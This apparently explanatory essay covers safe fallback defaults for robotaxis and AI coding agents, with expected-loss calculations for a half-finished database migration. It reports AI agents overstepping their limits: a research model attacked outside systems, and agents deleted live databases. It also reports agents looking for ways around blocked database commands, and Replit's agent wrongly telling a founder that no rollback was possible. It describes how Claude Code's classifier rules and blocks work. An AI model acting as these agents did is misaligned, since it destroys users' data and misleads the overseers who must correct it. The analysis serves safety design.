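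- The car was already in the outermost lane. Its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for another place to stop.

If either piece of information had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was. The software had also stopped classifying the object as a pedestrian, but this made no difference, because it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. Cruise therefore had a safe default for when the software could not identify an object, but apparently not for when it could not determine where the object was.

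The Cruise robotaxi stopped again only because its wheels were turning unevenly, which the software treated as a fault. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the car might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman, a safety engineer, argues that a car should wait briefly for such help after a collision, even if it blocks the road. He suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed Cruise towards a design that moved at once.

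Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and changed it so that a car would stay still in the same situation. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Designers are unlikely to find such a rare exception through ordinary driving, so they have to look for it deliberately.

### The minimal risk condition

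Cruise had programmed the car to pull over in order to reach a "minimal risk condition", the driving industry's term for a safe default. Stanford CIS (2022), a law school research centre, summarises it as where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip cannot or should not continue. In the most automated cars, the system must reach this condition without a driver's help. Koopman points out that the standard definition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which, despite the name, need not be the option with the lowest risk.

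How a vehicle should stop depends on the road and the fault. The British standards body BSI gives two examples in its definition, *Minimal risk condition*. A car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road may move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt immediately.

Standards largely leave this choice to manufacturers. ISO (2024) sets minimum requirements for the manoeuvre but does not cover the decision to start one, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the cases. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a car must make such a stop, but not how it does so or its exact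 final state. The drafters had also begun to rename the manoeuvre. A May 2026 amendment listed on GlobalAutoRegs replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with the more accurate "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

Cruise's fallback failed because it relied on the same mistaken assessment of the setting that had made a fallback necessary. A default for an unknown setting should depend on as little information about that setting as possible. Staying still requires less information than pulling over, because the car can do it without detecting what is around or beneath it, though staying still can also be the wrong choice.

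### Waymo: cars that waited

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, which its cars treat as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the software sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in already congested streets. Waymo then paused the service and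 told its cars to pull over and park.

The company's account does not give the number of requests or the length of the waits, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose 20 people each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 40 a minute. Hardly anyone waits if 30 requests arrive each minute, but if 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour it holds 600 requests, and a new one waits 15 minutes.

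Asking a person works well if the cars need help at different times, but a power cut affects them all at once. The stopped cars also got in each other's way. Stanford CIS points out that staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if staff deal with each car separately.

Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. But Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman as saying that regulators should now require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

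A company with hundreds of agents could face the same queue. If someone renamed a server that all the agents used, many of them might ask for approval within minutes, and the few people on duty would either fall behind or approve requests without reading them.

### When the checker gives no verdict

Claude Code mostly follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule in auto mode, now the default for most interactive sessions. According to Anthropic, the harness denies an action if the classifier's verdict never arrives or is unreadable. When Anthropic's server reviews the actions, ten consecutive responses without a verdict can end the agent's turn.

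The classifier also blocks some deletions because its input doesn't show what they would delete. The command `rm -rf "$VAR"` removes whatever folder the variable `VAR` names, so the classifier blocks it if nothing in the input gives `VAR` a value. The agent can clear the block by writing out the folder's path. This is more useful than a bare refusal because it makes the agent supply the missing fact, though the path may still not show whether the folder matters to anyone.

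Anthropic does not apply the rule everywhere. If the classifier cannot determine whether a code repository is public, it does not block an upload for that reason alone, but applies its other rules to the content. The classifier also reviews a subagent's work before the main agent reads the subagent's report. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still gets the report, with a note to verify the work. The subagent has already acted by then, so withholding the report would not prevent any damage and could hide it.

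After repeated blocks, auto mode returns to asking the user, but an unattended run continues without the blocked action because nobody is there to ask. The agent can then finish any work that does not depend on that action, but it also has time to look for a way around the block, as some agents did when a database rejected their commands. Ending the agent's turn, as Codex does, prevents this but may leave the job unfinished.

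### A way to give up

An agent can choose to stop only if it has a way to do so. Anthropic tested adding one with the research model that had attacked outside systems after its practice target shut down. In replays, the researchers changed the model's instructions so that it could end the task with a particular command if it believed that a failure in its environment had made the task impossible. It had to give a valid justification, and it would not be penalised.

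In every replay, the model abandoned the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When the researchers started replays from a later point, where the model was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. The target was still missing, but by then the model had found an internet connection to explore. The drop also fits Anthropic's suspicion that models tend to continue whatever they have started.

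Another experiment shows why the exit mattered. When the model had only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it never attacked them, but instead of dropping the task, it always looked for a simulated target.

The new instructions gave the model a command, permission to use it and a promise of no penalty, so the experiment cannot show which of the three had the effect. Anthropic also does not report how often the same offer would lead a model to abandon work it could have finished, a kind of laziness Anthropic had feared similar training tasks would encourage. Asking the model to justify stopping helps, because a person can read the justification and restart the task.

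Whoever takes over also needs to know what the agent has done. In the database experiments by Kaya and colleagues, the agent left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials in which it caused damage, mostly because it ran out of turns before it could report. A harness could prevent this by reserving the last few turns for a report, or by keeping its own record of every change.

### Undoing, delaying and expiring

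Rolling back means returning a system to an earlier state. Many databases can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect only when the agent commits it and can be cancelled as a whole until then. Databases differ in whether this also works for changes to a table's structure, which Kaya and colleagues list as an important difference. After a commit, the agent needs a backup to roll back.

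Restoring a backup may not undo every change. In MySQL and MariaDB, one of the scripted mistakes created an administrator account that remained after the researchers restored the data. Restoring an old copy of a live database can also erase orders that customers have placed since. And an agent is not a reliable judge of what it can undo. After deleting a founder's database, Replit's agent told the founder that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback feature recovered the data.

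Delaying an irreversible step leaves time to cancel it. The 48-hour delay that Railway introduced after the PocketOS deletion protects live data even if neither the agent nor the interface identifies it as live. The drawback is that deletion no longer frees space immediately, and data that someone urgently needs to destroy remains for two more days. A delay helps only if the agent cannot shorten it and someone notices the mistake in time. Kaya and colleagues observe that the data at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS survived because of a layer that the agent could not reach. A delay does not help once a password has leaked, but a harness could similarly hold an outgoing email for ten minutes.

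Permissions that expire limit how long an agent can act on an old judgement about the setting. When a sandboxed command in Claude Code's auto mode needs network access, the agent names the addresses, and the classifier's approval opens them for that command alone. Bypass mode, by contrast, can last for a whole session. Because an agent can move from a test copy to a live system within seconds, ending a permission whenever the agent connects to a different system or uses a different credential would be better than relying on a time limit.

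Limits on an agent should last until someone lifts them, but Claude Code can lose limits stated in conversation when it compacts its context.

An expiry in the middle of a job can itself cause damage, so the harness needs to let the agent finish or undo what it has begun. The choice depends on the downsides of each.

### A half-finished migration

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders in batches from an old database table to a new one, and will delete the old table at the end. Halfway through, it notices that customers have written to the database within the last hour, although the database is labeled "staging". Given the evidence in the earlier example, the probability that the database is live is 34%.

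If it is live, the shop's website can find only the orders that are still in the old table, which costs $2,000 an hour. The agent has three choices, and all the costs are invented:

- **Continue.** On a live system, the agent deletes a table that the website needs, along with orders that customers have just placed. This costs $100,000. On a test copy it costs nothing.
- **Stop and wait for a person.** It is night, and someone will look in ten hours. On a live system the wait costs $20,000, and the person then rolls the change back for another $5,000. On a test copy the delay costs $200.
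- **Roll back now.** Moving the orders back takes two hours, which costs $4,000 on a live system. Repeating the job later costs $1,000 on either system.

The expected loss is the cost on a live system times 0.34, plus the cost on a test copy times 0.66.

| Choice | Cost if live | Cost if a test copy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | $100,000 | $0 | $34,000 |
| Stop and wait | $25,000 | $200 | $8,632 |
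| Roll back | $5,000 | $1,000 | $2,360 |

Rolling back is clearly best, even though the database is probably a test copy. Stopping is more than three times as bad because it leaves the website broken all night, although it looks cautious.

The best choice changes with the probability *p* that the database is live. Stopping and rolling back cost the same when

25,000*p* + 200(1 − *p*) = 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*)

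which gives *p* = 800/20,800, or 3.8%. The same method puts the boundary between continuing and stopping at 0.27%.

| Probability that the database is live | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.27% | Continue |
| 0.27% to 3.8% | Stop and wait |
| Above 3.8% | Roll back |

In the earlier example, the probability was about 2% if the agent had good reason to trust the "staging" label, and in that case the agent should stop. At 34% or 51%, it should roll back. The agent therefore does not need a precise estimate, as long as it recognises that the probability is well above 4%.

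An agent's estimates may be least reliable when it most needs them. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze et al., 2026) reports that statistical models predicted coding agents' errors better when they included earlier errors from the same session. The evidence is preliminary because the test sessions contained only 52 errors. Still, if an agent has just misread one sign of its setting, that is some reason for the harness to put less weight on its reading of the next sign.

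Delaying the deletion would change the decision more than better evidence would. If the old table remains recoverable for 48 hours, continuing on a live system might cost $9,000 instead of $100,000. With those figures, continuing is the best choice when the probability that the system is live is 20% or lower, and stopping overnight is never best. At 34%, rolling back still has a slightly lower expected cost ($2,360 against $3,060), but a wrong choice no longer matters much.

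### When to check first

The agent could also check whether the database is live before it chooses. If the check gave a certain answer immediately, the agent would roll back on a live system and continue on a test copy. Its expected loss would be 0.34 × $5,000, or $1,700, which is $660 less than if it rolled back without checking. The agent should therefore pay no more than $660 for the check.

Waiting for the answer reduces that sum. Each hour of waiting costs $2,000 if the database is live and $20 if it is a test copy, so the expected cost is $693 an hour. A check is worth making if the answer arrives within about 57 minutes. It is worth asking a colleague who is awake and answers messages, but an agent that waits an hour in a queue like Waymo's would have done better to roll back at once.

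The check also has to be reliable. If a free, instant check mistakes a live system for a test copy, the agent continues and loses $100,000 instead of $5,000. When the probability that the system is live is 34%, the check does more harm than good if it misses more than about 2% of live systems (660 ÷ (0.34 × 95,000)). Anthropic's research model would fall far short of this standard, since it wrongly decided that the internet was a replica in 75% of replays. A team-maintained list of live systems, consulted by the harness, is more likely to meet it.

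Checking is much cheaper before the first batch, when nothing is half finished. Waiting overnight at that point costs nothing if the website is live and $200 if it is a test copy, so the expected loss is $132. Halfway through the migration, the expected loss from the same wait is $8,632. Refusing to proceed is as safe as Saltzer and Schroeder's rule assumes if the migration hasn't started.

Auto mode blocks migrations on production systems by default. But if the classifier accepts a "staging" label at the start and blocks only the final deletion, the migration stops half finished, and in an unattended run nobody is there to approve the next step. The harness should instead review the whole migration before the first batch runs, and approve the rollback steps at the same time.
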